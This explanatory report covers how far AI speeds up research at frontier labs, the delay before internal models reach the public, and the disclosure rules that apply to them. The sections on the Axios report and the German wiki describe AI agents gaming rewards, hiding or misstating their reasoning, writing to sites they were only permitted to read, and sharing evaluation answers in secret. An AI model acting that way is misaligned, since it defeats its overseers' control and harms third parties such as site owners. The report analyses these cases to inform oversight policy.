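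Without the Mythos models, the newer Opus models' scores rise by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models' 27 to 29. The Opus models may be catching up because Anthropic can use Mythos to help train them. This can't last, because the two lines would soon cross. dprkay thinks the pace has recently doubled but was closer to 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026. The error bars are wide enough that a single straight line or a smooth curve might also fit the true scores.

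All of these estimates except the lowest show a substantial acceleration, but only some are close to a factor of two. The scores alone therefore don't establish that Anthropic has met its threshold, and METR's firmer judgement depends on evidence the public can't see.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of labour

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She used the assessment's conclusion to estimate that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold.

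A model's capability depends on how much computing goes into training it and how efficiently the training uses that computing. Researchers improve only the efficiency. If progress doubles while training computing keeps growing at its old rate, the whole increase has to come from efficiency. Suppose computing and efficiency each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two to four would require three units from efficiency, so it would have to improve three times as fast. If efficiency had contributed two units for every one from computing, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

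Improving efficiency takes both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so if the supply of computing stays on its old path, progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour must then speed up by a factor of four to nine to make progress two to three times as fast.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly the old rate, so the extra labour has to come from AI. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, AI would need to speed up researchers by perhaps ten times. Redwood Research had described the same kind of speed-up, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because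 they would have to coordinate.

The result is very sensitive to the starting figure, because the calculation widens the gap and then squares it. The table assumes that computing and efficiency used to contribute equally, and leaves out the last step.

| Overall pace | Pace of efficiency gains | Required speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
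| 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore corresponds to a range from less than threefold to 25-fold. The figure of 1.8 comes from attributing only 80% of the increase in a doubling to AI.

The other assumptions matter almost as much:

- Labour could be more or less important than experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, Cotra's four to nine becomes 3.5 to 7.4. With an exponent of 0.3, it becomes 10 to 39.
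- AI might also help researchers get more from their experiments. If it doubled the value of each hour of computing, making efficiency improve three times as fast would take a 4.5-fold speed-up of labour instead of a ninefold one.
- Labour may be a poor substitute for experiments. If it is as poor a substitute as code was for other work in Kwa's low case, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of efficiency gains, and a threefold rise would need some other cause.
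- If the acceleration is recent, as dprkay suspects, researchers have used up fewer of the easy improvements, and the rise from nine to ten or more may not have happened yet.

Kwa calculated that a 3.5-fold speed-up would be enough to double the pace. This figure is lower than Cotra's mostly because Kwa applied the doubling to research output, while Cotra applied it to the models' overall progress, part of which comes from training compute that researchers don't control. The policy's threshold refers to overall progress, so Cotra's version matches it more closely.

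Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up is surprisingly close to the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff. Since the calculation can produce almost any speed-up from threefold to 25-fold, the match is weak support for either number. METR's estimate was a large surprise to at least one careful forecaster, Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

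Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That requires each new model to add enough labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and enough computing power for experiments. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check the forecast's most important assumption.

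## Unreleased models: how long the public waits to learn

METR's estimate for Anthropic relied partly on scores from models the company had not released. People who follow AI through product launches learn about such models weeks or months after staff start using and testing them, if at all.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and ran on GPT-3.5. By then OpenAI had had the much stronger GPT-4 for about three months, but millions of people formed their first impression of modern AI from the older model.

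### The interval in 2025 and 2026

Developers seldom say when they finished training a model, so the intervals for recent models are incomplete. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says developers usually use a model internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it and 15 weeks before the public could use a model of that class. OpenAI announced o3 about four months before releasing it, and said it would not release its Olympiad model for months.

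In those two cases the public at least knew that the model existed, but a company can also keep a model entirely to itself. Of the 20 AI researchers in the interview study who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers. One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and use it to teach the cheaper models they sell. Customers would then never use the strongest model, and the public could learn little about the company's capabilities from the products on sale.

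A released model can also be more capable inside the company than outside it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* counts a public model as internal use if staff run it with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) would include any model that does privileged work in a laboratory, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This broader definition makes sense for loss of control, because the danger depends on what the model has access to. But unreleased models matter most for judging how far AI has advanced, and their abilities are the hardest for outsiders to assess.

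### What a delay hides

If the best time horizon doubles every T months, public evidence that is d months old understates the current horizon by a factor of 2^(d/T). METR's November update gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months. With a six-month delay, the factor is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If public evidence showed a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, the internal horizon would be about 127 hours, or just over three working weeks.

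The same delay hides more than it used to because progress is faster:

| Delay | Example | Factor if horizons double every 3.6 months | Factor if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Mythos Preview, staff use to announcement | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 15 weeks | Mythos Preview, staff use to a public model of its class | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | – | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 months | GPT-4, end of training to release | 3.8 | 2.0 |
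| 12 months | – | 10 | 3.3 |

The calculation assumes that internal and public models follow the same trend, with the public ones a fixed number of months behind. This may overstate or understate the capability gap between them. Developers often keep improving a model after staff first get it, so the first internal version may be weaker than the one the public sees. This seems to have happened with Mythos Preview, whose early version was close to GPT-5.5. But if companies sell only their smaller models, the gap could be larger than the delay suggests.

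A changing delay would also distort the trend. Suppose internal horizons double every 3.6 months and the delay grows from three months to six over a year. The public sees only nine months of progress in those twelve months, so the doubling time appears to be 4.8 months. Commentators would reasonably report a slowdown, even though internal progress had continued at the same rate and only the releases had slowed.

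Testing adds to the wait. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, so their November results exclude models the companies were using only internally that month. Even reviewers with inside access can be slow to report. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, 113 days later. At the November doubling time, the best horizon would have doubled in that period. METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. That judgement may be correct, but it may not hold for the November models.

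### The Axios report

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, because the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

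According to the sources, more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

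An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to allow more security work.

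Neither response disputed that stronger internal models exist. But the report gives no scores, and "far more powerful" could describe the ordinary delay before a model is released. A six-month lead would more than triple the time horizon at the same pace of progress. The sources were anonymous, and rumours of frighteningly strong models can be good for business, especially for a company that had sold shares to the public five days earlier. However, many of the sources were accusing their own executives of losing touch with the risks, which makes it less likely that they were trying to promote their companies.

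The best public evidence comes from mathematics, where an unreleased research version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A large lead there doesn't establish an equally large lead in hacking or biology.

As Anthropic's reply also suggests, a company that withholds a dangerous model makes its customers safer, but the public loses its main source of information about what AI can do. The company's own staff and computers remain exposed to the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that nobody outside could tell whether companies tested internal models as thoroughly as the ones they sold, and that problems might come to light only after something failed.

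### The German wiki

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that, in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German website, and used it to share tips on cheating in their evaluations. The public learned of this failure from someone other than OpenAI.

The agents had been doing a harmless task, looking up information on the web under a time limit. OpenAI meant to let them read web pages but not edit them. But the agents discovered that on this wiki, an ordinary request to load a page could also change its contents. Outside researchers later found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Some of the agents shared answers, impersonated the site's owners, or tried to predict which questions they would get next.

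Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, gives the dates:

- **24 May:** an agent first succeeds in writing to the wiki.
- **21–22 June:** visits come from OpenAI's own internet addresses, and the agents' activity then dies out.
- **9–13 July:** another group of OpenAI's agents attacks Hugging Face.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes a technical report on that attack, without mentioning the wiki.
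- **4 September:** the researchers and Reuters make the wiki story public.

If the June visits mean OpenAI had found the posts, it kept quiet for about ten and a half weeks. Internet addresses alone can't show who at the company understood what. But unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

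In its public statement, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the incident. It described the case as misalignment, meaning the system had not followed human intentions, and said it was similar to cases it had already disclosed. It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. On 16 September, it published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months.

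The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI was unsure what form a disclosure should take, but it is a weak excuse for leaving the wiki out of a long report on a closely related attack. Mowshowitz accepts that the wiki posts revealed no ability that the later events didn't also reveal. The posts were valuable because they showed, 17 days before the Hugging Face attack began, that agents given a harmless task would coordinate in secret and get around their restrictions.

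Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, doubts that the attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. That is hard to establish, because OpenAI apparently had the information and the attack happened anyway. Disclosure would at least have given other website owners a reason to check their logs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its logs after the story came out. On 5 October it said it had found unapproved edits and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, all by agents it believed were OpenAI's (Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026)). Their traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May, five months earlier. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

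### What companies must disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's Code of Practice all address the risks of internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* finds that all three require developers to plan for those risks and to report on their safeguards and any remaining risk. The rules differ in who gets the information and when.

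| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who learns what, and when | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The public gets a safety framework, and a report on each new model at release. The state gets summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months, and critical incidents within 15 days | Covered, mostly through reports to the state |
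| RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | The public gets a safety framework. The state gets safety incidents within 72 hours | Covered in the developer's risk plans |
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is in force | The EU's AI Office gets a report on each model around its release, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Covered in part, and the limits are disputed |
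| Federal proposals | None is law | A new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate models | Depends on the proposal |

None of the three existing sets of rules requires a company to tell the public about a dangerous ability on the day it finds one. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a model when it releases the model, so the law doesn't shorten the delay before release. Officials may know more in the meantime, but the incident reports they receive are confidential, and the state's first annual summary, without company names, is not due until 2027.

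The wiki incident probably fell outside US transparency laws. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the laws passed so far would not cover such events. Most of SB 53's categories of critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. One covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether cheating on web searches qualifies.

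European law may reach further. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets the deadline in days. If the incident counted as serious and OpenAI learned of it on 22 June, a 15-day limit would have expired on 7 July, two days before the Hugging Face attack. The report would still have gone to the AI Office, not to Hugging Face.

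The AI Act is less clear about models that never go on sale. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model internally for its whole lifetime, possibly to build more capable successors. The Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for a research model, but a regulator could answer that the model is essential to the company's next product if it writes most of that product's code.

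Three major proposals were pending in Washington in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but wouldn't require it for models the company doesn't release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, the clearest way to reach internal models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

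### How soon to tell

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information, such as unpatched software flaws. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. These details could also help rivals speed up, which was the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence. A company that has just finished training a model may not yet know what the model can do, so an immediate announcement could easily be wrong.

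Anthropic responded to this delay in October by starting to give a small outside team from METR access similar to an employee's, with METR free to publish its conclusions. METR now learns about models sooner, but the public still has to trust a summary. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is too little, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Other researchers need to see the evidence to develop rules like those an auditor uses to check a company's accounts.

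METR has proposed ways to keep the public better informed about the risk that developers lose control of advanced AI. It had already made a broader case in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which argued that the public has a right to understand what companies are developing, so that people can prepare or object. The paper gave the example of an image generator without safeguards that can produce a convincing photograph of any scene. People who don't know such a tool exists have less reason to suspect photographs and are easier to fool. METR recommended testing models earlier and forecasting their abilities better, instead of concentrating tests just before release.

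Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recommends that companies disclose breakthrough capabilities as soon as they discover them. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues there that earlier disclosure would give the public more time to prepare. The article also recommends more detailed projections of the risks over the coming months and years.

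Most reasons for secrecy concern methods and details, while most reasons for disclosure concern the existence of an ability, so a company can often reveal that an ability exists and withhold the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in December when they announced that they had found cryptographic weaknesses but withheld the attacks. Even a bare announcement helps competitors, who learn that something is possible and worth trying. The date a company finished training a model reveals much less. OpenAI published that date for GPT-4, and if companies did so for every model, including unreleased ones, outsiders could measure the delay instead of guessing it.
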